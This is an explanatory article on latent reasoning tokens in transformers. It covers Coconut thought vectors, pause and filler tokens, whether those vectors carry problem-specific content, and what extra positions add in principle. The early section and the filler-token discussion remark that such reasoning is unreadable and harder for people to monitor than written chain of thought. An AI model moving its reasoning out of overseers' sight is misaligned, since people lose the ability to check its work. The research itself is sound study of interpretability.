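# Fixed patterns and input-specific content in the latent reasoning tokens of transformers

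## What are latent reasoning tokens, and what are they supposed to do?

A latent reasoning token is a step in a language model's computation that takes up a place in the text sequence but contains no word. Most language models that reason before they answer write out a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps in words or arithmetic. A model with latent reasoning tokens replaces some or all of these written steps with vectors (long lists of numbers) that it passes back into itself before it answers. Each of these vectors is called a thought vector, and its place in the sequence is called a latent position. Researchers also use the names "continuous thought" and "latent thought".

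The best-known method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It is attractive because it is fast and because a vector might hold more than a word can, but people can't read the vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that a written chain of thought, though known to be unreliable, at least gives people something to monitor.

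### From a question to the next word

Much of this research uses GSM8k, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In one problem, John's grass grows half an inch a month, and when it reaches 4 inches he pays $100 to have it cut back to 2. How much does he pay per year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 / 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 / 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 100 × 3 = 300 dollars.

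A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits the problem into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of fixed length. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), and each layer adds something to the vector. The vector at the token "4" starts out representing a generic 4, and by the upper layers it may also encode that this 4 is the height in inches at which John calls the gardener. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

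Information moves between positions through attention. In each layer the model computes three vectors from every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

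Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A key that matches the query well gets a large weight, so the position where the model needs the growth rate can pull in the value stored at "half an inch". (Real models run several of these comparisons side by side in each layer.)

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can compute a position's keys and values once and reuse them. It stores them in the key-value cache, which grows with every new position, as Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. When a model with latent positions writes its answer, it can use the keys and values from those positions, but it can use the ones from the question just as easily.

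To generate text, the model uses the final-layer hidden state at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. That token's embedding becomes the input at the next position, and the process repeats.

### Feeding the vector back

In written chain of thought, the model repeats this loop for every token of "4 − 2 = 2", each time reducing a large vector to one vocabulary item. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that if the hidden state also represented a second plausible step, the model discards that step when it selects the token. This slightly overstates the loss, because the final-layer state is not passed on but the keys and values at that position stay in the cache.

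Zhu and colleagues calculate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers has room for 40,960. The larger figure is the most the vector could carry, and it would be the same even if the vector never changed from one problem to the next.

Coconut leaves out the collapse. Let $x$ be the question plus a marker that opens latent mode, and let $h_0$ be the final-layer hidden state at that marker. For latent positions $k = 1, \dots, K$:

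$$z_k = h_{k-1}, \qquad h_k = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, z_1, \dots, z_k\big)_{\text{last}}$$

$F_\theta$ is the entire transformer with weights $\theta$, $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the question and marker, and "last" means the final-layer hidden state at the last position. The thought vector $z_k$ is the previous position's output, used as input in place of a word embedding.

With three latent positions, the grass problem runs like this:

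1. The model reads the question and the opening marker. The hidden state at the marker, $h_0$, has had access to the whole question through attention. It goes in at the first latent position as $z_1$, passes up through all the layers, and comes out as $h_1$.
2. $h_1$ goes in at the second latent position as $z_2$. In every layer this position can attend to the question, the marker and the first latent position. Out comes $h_2$.
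3. $h_2$ goes in at the third latent position as $z_3$, which can attend to everything before it.

The model then receives a closing marker with its ordinary embedding and writes "300". The answer can use information from the latent positions only through attention to their stored keys and values.

The recurrence does not require the first latent position to hold the 2 inches, the second the 4 months and the third the 3 cuts. Every latent position can attend to the question, so a thought vector could contain nothing about John's lawn and the later computation could still get the half inch from the prompt. Some write-ups leave this out, which makes the thought vectors look more essential than they are. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, shortens the recurrence to $h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1})$, as though each thought depended only on the one before.

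### Replacing written steps, one stage at a time

Nobody knows what the right thought vector for a problem would be, so there is no target to train it on directly. Hao and colleagues got round this with a curriculum, adapted from earlier work on gradually deleting written reasoning. Training starts on ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$ they replace the first $k$ written steps with latent positions and leave the rest as text. With one latent position per step (shown as ●), the grass problem goes through these forms:

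| Stage | What stands between question and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 1 | ●, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 2 | ● ●, 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 3 | ● ● ●, 100×3=300 |
| Final | ● ● ● |

For their main GSM8k runs, they used two latent positions per step, for a total of six in the final stage. At test time the model always gets six, whether the problem needs one step or five. They also tried a classifier that decides when to stop, but it worked about as well as the fixed number.

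The loss counts only the text that remains. With written steps $s_1, \dots, s_M$, answer $y$ and one latent position per step, stage $k$ minimises

$$-\log p_\theta\big(s_{k+1}, \dots, s_M,\, y \mid x,\, z_1, \dots, z_k\big).$$

Thought vectors are continuous, so the training signal can flow back through them and adjust how the model produces them. Training is slow because $n$ latent positions take $n+1$ passes through the network, one after another.

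This loss rewards whatever helps to predict the text still to come. Hao and colleagues explicitly deny that it encourages compression, although *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes each stage as learning to compress the deleted steps into a latent state. The formula supports Hao and colleagues, because the prediction is conditioned on the question $x$ as well as the thought vectors. If the layers can work out "12 / 4 = 3" from the question alone, the loss falls just as far with thought vectors that carry no information about the deleted steps.

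*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) produces the same kind of model with a different training method. One network learns two tasks at once. As teacher it writes out the reasoning, and as student it uses six latent positions instead. A distillation loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer, but only at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". The thought vectors have no training target here either.

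Latent visual reasoning applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) also feed hidden states back in the same way, but during the first phase of training they push each one towards the embedding of an image patch from the region that matters to the question. These vectors therefore start with a target that depends on the input. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) describes a related method that drops the image target in its second phase and trains on the text alone, because the target can draw capacity away from answering correctly.

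### The scratchpad claim

The usual account of all these models is that thought vectors work as a scratchpad, where the model stores an intermediate result in a latent position and uses it in later steps. Kshirsagar says the field has largely taken this for granted.

Hao and colleagues also made the stronger claim that a thought vector can hold several candidate next steps at once. Their evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built from invented categories ("every shumpus is a rempus"), in which the solver must find a path from a named character to one of two possible categories. They interrupted the model after one latent position, made it continue in words, and looked at the probabilities of the next category. In their worked example, the top candidate, "lempus", had a probability of only 0.33, and the rest was spread over the alternatives. After two latent positions, the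 model put 0.87 on "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They interpret this as something like breadth-first search, in which a solver keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones later.

The example is suggestive, but the model computes those probabilities from the whole puzzle as well as the thought vector. A spread over several words shows that the model had not settled on a prediction, but not that the vector stored the candidates. Aswal and colleagues later found the same pattern in a model trained without the feedback loop.

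The accuracy figures that launched the method came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Training method | GSM8k (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Question and answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of thought vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answers straight away, but well below written reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, against 0.26 for written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. This result suggested that latent reasoning could do more than save tokens.

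The bottom row complicates that, because pause tokens did as well as the thought vectors on ProsQA, to within the margin of error, even though a pause token has the same learned embedding for every problem. The content of the vectors that Coconut feeds back therefore did not produce the jump from 77 to 97. On GSM8k, Coconut scored ten points higher than pause tokens, which is better evidence that the feedback does something, although a difference between two training runs cannot show what the vectors contain.

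The gains also shrank on newer models. Using one latent position per step instead of answering directly raised GSM8k accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% on Llama 3.2-3B, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% on Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that heavy pretraining on language makes the switch to latent reasoning harder for larger models. CODI did better, scoring 43.7% on GPT-2 against 44.1% for written reasoning in the same experiments. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in their review, *Reasoning Beyond Language*, that methods which add continuous thoughts after pretraining often match written reasoning on standard benchmarks but rarely exceed it. They also warned that the field had no clear metric for distinguishing latent reasoning from a shortcut straight from input to output.

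Accuracy cannot show whether the scratchpad holds anything about the particular problem, because a model can score well with a full scratchpad or an empty one. Kshirsagar's chess model played about as many legal moves when he replaced its thought vectors with a single fixed vector. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that a latent token *can* depend on the image, the question and the latent tokens before it, but a trained model may not use that information. If thought vectors are a scratchpad, the ones for the problem about John's lawn should differ from the ones for a problem about train tickets, and the difference should relate to the content of the problems.

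## What separates a fixed scaffold from an input-conditioned representation?

Kshirsagar calls the thought vectors of his chess model "a fixed, learned scaffold, not a board-conditioned representation", because they barely changed from one board to the next. To make that contrast exact, take the thought vector $z_k(x)$ that a model feeds in at latent position $k$ when the input is $x$, and split it into two parts:

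$$z_k(x) = m_k + d_k(x)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average thought vector at position $k$ over many inputs, and $d_k(x)$ is the deviation from that average for input $x$. In a pure fixed scaffold, $d_k(x) = 0$ for every $x$, so the model produces the same vector at position $k$ for the problem about John's lawn and a problem about train tickets. In an input-conditioned representation, the deviations aren't zero, and someone who knew the model's encoding could recover facts about $x$ from them.

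The size of a thought vector's deviation from the average doesn't determine whether we can recover facts about the problem from it. Suppose thought vectors had only two numbers, and two lawn problems produced (10, 0.4) and (10, 0.2). The average is (10, 0.3), so the deviations are tiny. If the second number is the months between cuts divided by ten, we can still recover from the vectors that one lawn needs cutting every four months and the other every two. If the second number instead tracked how many words the problem has, the deviations could be just as large but contain no information about the grass.

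Mutual information expresses the same idea in bits. It measures how much a look at the vector narrows down what the input could have been:

$$I(X; Z_k) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z_k)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input before $Z_k$ is known, and $H(X \mid Z_k)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the input is one of eight equally likely chess boards, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A fixed scaffold leaves all eight boards possible, so it carries 0 bits. If White is to move on four of the boards and the vector depends only on whose turn it is, four boards remain possible and the vector carries 1 bit. If every board has its own vector, the vector carries all 3 bits. Subtracting $m_k$ changes none of these numbers, because $m_k$ is the same for every board, so the deviation keeps all the information the vector carries about the input.

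Strictly, any variation in the thought vectors across inputs, however small, makes them input-conditioned, and in a real model this variation is almost never exactly zero. Thought vectors can be nearly identical across inputs and still carry information about them. Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, found this in LatentChem, a model that passes through ten latent positions before it describes or modifies a molecule. By the fourth position, the spread between molecules was only 2.3% of the vectors' typical size. Yet probes (simple models trained to predict a fact from a vector) could partly predict how many rings a molecule had from the average of its thought vectors. Adding this average to the molecule's size as a predictor raised the explained share of the variation in ring count by 39 percentage points.

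### Changing from step to step

A scaffold can be the same for every input without being the same at every position. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use a finer split that keeps the two kinds of variation apart. In the notation for thought vectors, it becomes:

$$m_k = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_k, \qquad d_k(x) = \mathrm{ctx}(x) + \mathrm{resid}_k(x)$$

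The overall average is $\mu$, and $\mathrm{pos}_k$ is what position $k$ adds to it for every input. $\mathrm{ctx}(x)$ is what input $x$ adds at every position, and $\mathrm{resid}_k(x)$ is what $x$ adds only at position $k$. If the same four-step pattern repeats for every input, $\mathrm{pos}_k$ is large, and $\mathrm{ctx}(x)$ and $\mathrm{resid}_k(x)$ are zero.

The chess model comes close to this. Its thought vectors at the same position had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 across boards (1 means that two vectors point the same way), but the vectors at the four positions for a single board had similarities of only 0.31 to 0.64 with each other. Image models can lose both kinds of variation. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that latent tokens in three such models were highly similar across problems, and that the later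 ones within a single problem also became nearly identical, which leaves little except $\mu$.

In LatentChem, the pattern of steps common to all molecules accounted for 96% of the variance in the thought vectors on the description task. That figure depends on how much the vectors differ between steps as well as between molecules. If all ten steps had looked alike, the common pattern would have explained very little of the variance, even if the molecules barely changed the vectors. The 2.3% spread is more useful because it doesn't depend on how much the steps differ.

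A large shared part is also normal in transformers that do no latent reasoning. Song and Zhong measured the size of the position component relative to the hidden states after removing the overall average. The ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on the same collection of web text. In these models, the part that depends on the text still clustered by topic. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) likewise separates a positional vector from a "semantic vector" that holds the context. So a large $m_k$ alone doesn't show that a model has stopped encoding its input.

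### Degrees of dependence on the input

Thought vectors can also depend slightly on the input. If they aren't all identical, the least they can encode is the step number, which is mostly what the chess vectors seem to encode.

Latent tokens might also encode the type of task. A model could use one set of vectors for all arithmetic problems and another for all logic puzzles. Tested on arithmetic alone, it would appear to have a pure scaffold, but on a mixture of both, the vectors' deviations from their average would carry one bit, identifying the type of task. Whether vectors are "fixed" therefore depends on which inputs went into the average. Kshirsagar tested only chess, so his measurements can't distinguish a scaffold for chess from a scaffold for all tasks. Li and colleagues tested two general-purpose models on 100 problems from five benchmarks, including questions about tables and about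 text in images. The latent tokens stayed highly similar across tasks, which suggests that they didn't clearly mark even the type of task.

A representation could also be a template with a few slots to fill in. Before reinforcement learning, the chess model often announced a checkmate that wasn't there, and it justified these claims in almost the same words on unrelated boards, changing little except the attacking piece and its square. This was written output, so it doesn't show that the thought vectors had the same structure, but they could. For the lawn problem, they might all share a pattern that amounts to "subtract, divide, divide, multiply", with small deviations for the 2 inches and the 4 months. Nearly all of each vector would be common to every problem, but the answer would still depend on the slots. Such a vector is input-conditioned, even though it would look like a scaffold to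 anyone who only measured how similar the vectors were.

### Presence and use

A vector can contain facts about the problem that have no effect on the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for what counts as a representation. Two of these are information, which requires the activations to bear information about some property, and use, which requires the system to use that information to do its task. An input-conditioned representation has to meet only the information criterion, while a scratchpad has to meet both.

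*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also requires that misrepresentation be possible, meaning that the internal state can get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* considers this unnecessary for something to count as a representation, but the requirement does suggest a useful experiment. If a thought vector holds the number of cuts per year, replacing it with a vector that encodes the wrong number should produce the correspondingly wrong bill.

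Presence and use can come apart in either direction. Here are four invented models, each of which uses three latent positions and correctly answers that John pays 300 dollars a year:

- Ledger encodes the 2 inches, the 4 months and the 3 cuts in its thought vectors, then multiplies the 3 cuts by 100 dollars. It has no other way of getting the number of cuts.
- Echo encodes the same numbers, but it works out the answer separately from the question.
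- Metronome has the same three vectors for every problem. They contain nothing about lawns, but the network has learned to do part of its arithmetic at those positions and fails without them.
- Ornament also has three vectors that never change, and it does all its arithmetic elsewhere.

Now replace each model's thought vectors with the ones it computes for a lawn that needs five cuts a year, or delete them altogether:

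| Model | Thought vectors | Needed? | Answer after replacement | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Varying | Yes | 500 | Wrong |
| Echo | Varying | No | 300 | 300 |
| Metronome | Fixed | Yes | 300 | Wrong |
| Ornament | Fixed | No | 300 | 300 |

Deletion can't tell Ledger from Metronome, and replacement can't tell Echo from either of the models with fixed vectors.

Pause tokens are an example of fixed vectors. When Aswal and colleagues removed them from a model trained on arithmetic, accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.4%. Removing them made almost no difference to a model trained the same way on logic puzzles, which scored 95.4% with the tokens and 95.6% without them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that irrelevant filler tokens, identical for every question, can affect a model's computation.

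LatentChem doesn't fit any single row, because the shared part of its thought vectors works like Metronome's vectors and the deviations work like Echo's. Lu and colleagues scored its descriptions of 200 molecules by their word overlap with reference descriptions. Deleting the thought vectors cut the score from 0.156 to 0.061, but giving each molecule another molecule's vectors lowered it by only 0.002, and giving every molecule the average vectors left it at 0.156. The score therefore depends on the shared part, $m_k$, and hardly at all on the deviations, $d_k(x)$, although the deviations contain readable chemical information.

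Even the dependence on $m_k$ is weaker than it looks, because the score counts only the final answer, and without the vectors the model moved most of its description out of the final answer and into numbered steps. An AI judge that read the full responses found no clear difference in chemical correctness. Lu and colleagues also looked for the misrepresentation effect in 600 runs where the model had to improve a molecule using another molecule's thought vectors. The model never returned the other molecule or the answer it had given for that molecule.

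Producing informative vectors and using them are also separate skills. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with vectors computed from a picture of the rotation as its intermediate steps. At test time, it scored 86% with the correct vectors but 30% with vectors from an unrelated picture, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it did use their content. But it scored only 33% with the vectors it generated itself. Viveiros and colleagues distinguish "latent bypass", where a model ignores its latent tokens, from "latent representation collapse", where the tokens become too alike to be informative. A model can have both problems. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found latent tokens that responded little to the input and had little influence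 on the output in some of the text models and all of the image models it tested.

Thought vectors can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't need them. Aswal and colleagues deleted Coconut's thought vectors on logic puzzles with almost no loss in performance. But when they strongly amplified the directions in those vectors to which the model's error was most sensitive, answers flipped more often than when they amplified random directions. They conclude that the model's use of these vectors is a matter of degree.

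### Three places where the input can be

So far this has all been about the thought vector, but information about the input can be in three places while a model is reasoning:

1. the thought vector, which enters at the bottom of the network at a latent position
2. the internal states that the layers then compute at that position
3. the prompt positions, where the model still has keys and values for the whole question.

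Knowing that the thought vector is fixed doesn't tell us what the other two contain. If $z_k(x) = m_k$ for every input, the latent position always starts from the same vector, but attention can add information from the question from the first layer on, so the internal states can differ from problem to problem.

In Coconut, the layers below the top can hold facts about John's lawn and pass them to later positions through attention, even if every thought vector is constant. Each thought vector is the top-layer output of the previous position, but later positions attend only to keys and values, which each layer computes from the states entering it.

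Aswal and colleagues ran their pause-token model on one arithmetic problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied the internal states at the latent positions from the first run into the second. In the later layers, this did more to restore the first run's output than copying the states from the prompt positions. The pause tokens were identical in both runs, so the information that changed the output must have been in the internal states rather than the input vectors at those positions. On logic puzzles, copying the states from the prompt positions restored the first run's output, while copying those from the latent positions had no effect.

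LatentChem's latent steps also update the model's encoding of the molecule, which gives it a second place to store information. Lu and colleagues left this updated encoding in place when they swapped the thought vectors, so it could have preserved whatever the swap removed. They tested this by restoring the original encoding and using the same fixed vectors for every molecule. The description score was 0.153, compared with 0.148 when the model used the original encoding with each molecule's own vectors. The model could still do chemistry specific to each molecule because the molecule remained in its input.

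The chess model's similarity of 0.99 applies only to the thought vectors. Kshirsagar also examined internal states at the latent positions, using a tool that translates a hidden state into the words the model is likely to produce, and got mostly incoherent output. This is some evidence that the internal states also lacked board-specific content, but the tool would miss any board information stored in a form that doesn't translate into single words. The prompt positions contained the full board throughout.

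## How can a token with fixed content still help the model?

Metronome, one of the four invented models above, needs its latent positions even though its vectors never change. Real transformers can work this way because attention brings information from the question into those positions, starting at the first layer.

### How a constant vector picks up the question

Suppose a latent position $i$ always receives the vector $e$. GPT-2 adds a second vector, $p_i$, to mark the position, and this is constant too as long as the questions are equally long. The first layer then works like this:

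1. The model computes the position's query from $e + p_i$. Both parts are constant, so the query is the same for every question.
2. It compares this query with the keys at the question's tokens. Those keys depend on the tokens, so the attention weights can differ between questions.
3. It takes the weighted sum of the values at those tokens, which also depend on the question, and adds the result to $e + p_i$.

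Leaving out normalisation and some fixed matrices, the state at position $i$ after this step is

$$h_i^{(1)}(x) = e + p_i + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, v_j(x)$$

$e + p_i$ is the same for a question about lawns as for one about trains, but the state after the first layer differs. The model computes the second layer's query from this state, so the query can now depend on the question.

Two copies of the same token can also do different jobs. Take the question "John has gardening bills of 100 and 40 dollars, and Mary has bills of 60 and 20. Who pays more?", followed by two identical pause tokens. Their position vectors differ, so their queries can differ. If only the amounts change from one question to the next, training could make the first pause attend to the two places where John's bills stand and the second to the two places where Mary's stand. With half the weight on each bill, the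 layer computes:

- at the first pause, ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70
- at the second pause, ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40.

In the next layer, the answer position attends to both pauses, compares 70 with 40 and produces "John". If John's bills are 30 and 20 instead, the input vectors at the two pauses stay the same, but the first pause now holds 25, the second still holds 40, and the answer is "Mary".

A real transformer wouldn't need pause tokens for a question this easy, because two attention heads at the answer position could fetch both averages directly. Extra positions help when a question requires more partial results at once than the existing positions can hold.

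### Pause tokens and rows of dots

The first tests on ready-made models found no benefit from filler tokens (meaningless symbols such as dots). Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite two 2023 evaluations of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. On common question-answering and maths benchmarks, both models did as well with filler tokens before the answer as they did when answering immediately.

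Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, suspected that a model has to learn to use the extra positions. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on ordinary web text, with copies of a pause token at a random 10% of the positions. They excluded pause-token predictions from the loss, so the model didn't have to learn where pauses would occur. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and ignored its output until the last pause.

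This model beat a conventionally trained one on eight of the nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a passage, and 8 points on a test of common sense. On GSM8k, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Introducing the pauses only at fine-tuning improved results on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and lowered accuracy on GSM8k.

To check whether training with pauses had simply produced a better model, the researchers also pretrained with pauses and then left them out. This gave clear gains on only two tasks, so most of the benefit must have come from the extra positions at test time. Adding more pauses didn't always help. Ten worked best on GSM8k, and the gain disappeared with fifty.

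Pfau and colleagues looked for a task that a model could not do without the extra positions. In their version of the 3SUM problem, the input is a list of short digit strings, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With the inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in each digit, which becomes 0 when the carry is dropped.

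One way to solve it in parallel is to give each pair its own dot. The dot for C and D adds them in one layer and gets 90. In the next layer, it attends to the inputs again to look for 10, the string that would bring 90 to zero, and finds it in B. The other dots check the other pairs at the same time, so the answer position only has to check whether any dot found a match.

A four-layer model trained from scratch solved lists of twelve strings with 100% accuracy when it had dots. Without them it reached 66%, close to guessing on this dataset, despite five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, the model learned the task with or without dots. The dots also held information useful for the answer. When Pfau and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer from fewer dots, 60% of the dots were enough for 98% accuracy.

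But the model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums. Trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which each step depended on the one before also failed to help in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning is written that way, so it seemed unlikely that ordinary language models would learn the skill from text.

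### Filler tokens in large models since 2025

Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems without written reasoning. Adding fixed filler such as "1 2 3 ..." before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* extended this to 13 models, with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer at once. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, without and with filler:

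| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but researchers can't insert the filler themselves through its interface, so selection effects may have distorted that figure.

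The effect isn't general. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written reasoning. Across its benchmarks as a whole, filler tokens had practically no effect at any length, and few individual benchmarks showed a significant change. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models slightly. If these models had only lacked computation, filler should have helped them too.

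A gain from filler also doesn't have to come from extra work on the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. On multiplication without solved examples, the gain remained. The filler positions can't have been multiplying the two numbers, because they had no access to them. They may have changed how the later positions distributed their attention, or merely shifted those positions along the sequence. Filler can also change a model's response style. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long responses.

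In other tasks, however, the filler positions carry partial results. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They read the hidden states at the filler dots with the logit lens, which translates a hidden state into the tokens it would produce if the model stopped at that layer. The first number (74 for tungsten) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

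This is the bills example in a model with 671 billion parameters, but the model might not use a number even if it is readable. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to two different facts, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run's ranking of possible answers, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. As with Aswal and colleagues' pause tokens, only the internal states could have carried the difference.

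In the two-fact questions, copying only the 12 dots where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the full effect, while the other 41 dots had little influence. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on two-fact addition. So partial results can be clearly readable even when the gain is small, and the masking experiment shows that a gain can occur with no access to the question.

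### Width and depth

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates, to describe what extra positions can add in principle. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length and the depth stays fixed, so the circuits can get wider as the input grows but not deeper. TC⁰ has the same limits on size and depth but also allows threshold gates, which check whether more than a certain number of their inputs are 1.

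London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved where pause tokens fit in. Write $\mathsf{TF}[p, d, b]$ for the problems that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve with numerical precision $p$, vectors of length $d$ and $b$ pause tokens. The entries 1, $L$ and $P$ mean constant, logarithmic and polynomial in the input length. Then

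$$\mathsf{TF}[1, L, 0] \subsetneq \mathsf{TF}[1, L, P] = \mathsf{AC}^0, \qquad \mathsf{TF}[L, L, P] = \mathsf{TC}^0$$

In the proof, each pause token represents a circuit gate or a wire between two gates, and the position vectors encode how they are connected. One transformer layer copies values along the wires and the next computes the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. Without pause tokens, the model has only as many positions as the input has symbols. This limits the size of the circuit it can simulate, and some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits.

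The first part of the formula is the only proof here that pause tokens strictly help, and it assumes constant precision and allows different weights for every input length. When one efficient procedure must generate the weights for every length, London and Kanade could prove a strict advantage only for a fixed number of layers and a faster-than-polynomial number of pause tokens. With logarithmic precision, they couldn't prove any advantage, because too little is known about the limits of TC⁰ circuits.

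Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC⁰ by a different route, using an idealised form of attention restricted to the best-matching positions. Their construction evaluates logical formulas such as "there are three inputs $i$, $j$ and $k$ that sum to zero". It assigns one blank token to each combination of $i$, $j$ and $k$, so a formula with $m$ variables needs about $n^m$ blanks for an input of length $n$. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), results of this kind hold up well when many of the modelling assumptions change, but numerical precision and depth do matter.

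All of this concerns what some set of weights could do, but training may not find those weights. London and Kanade trained a two-layer transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Without pause tokens, its accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the strings were 100 bits long, and with them it did far better. But that was after they added training labels for the intermediate results. When trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance at any length.

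Adding pause tokens doesn't make a model deeper. London and Kanade also proved that for any number of layers, there is a larger number that lets a model solve more problems, even if both models get polynomially many pauses. In the lawn problem, for example, the model has to compute 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, and each step needs the previous result. If each step takes one layer, the chain takes three layers however many pause tokens there are, because the positions in a layer are computed in parallel and can't use each other's results from that layer.

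Brauer and colleagues saw something similar when DeepSeek V3 worked on systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They present this as a visual comparison on one task.

Unlike adding pause tokens, feeding a vector back lengthens the chain of computation, because the top layer's output re-enters at the bottom. In a model with 12 layers and six pause tokens, the longest chain from question to answer passes through 12 layers. With six thought vectors instead, it passes through 84, because producing each vector takes 12 layers and the final pass takes another 12. Goyal and colleagues point out that written reasoning gains depth in the same way, since every token the model writes goes back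 in at the bottom. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a related result for padded transformers that repeat a block of layers. The more often the block repeats as the input grows, the harder the problems the model can solve.

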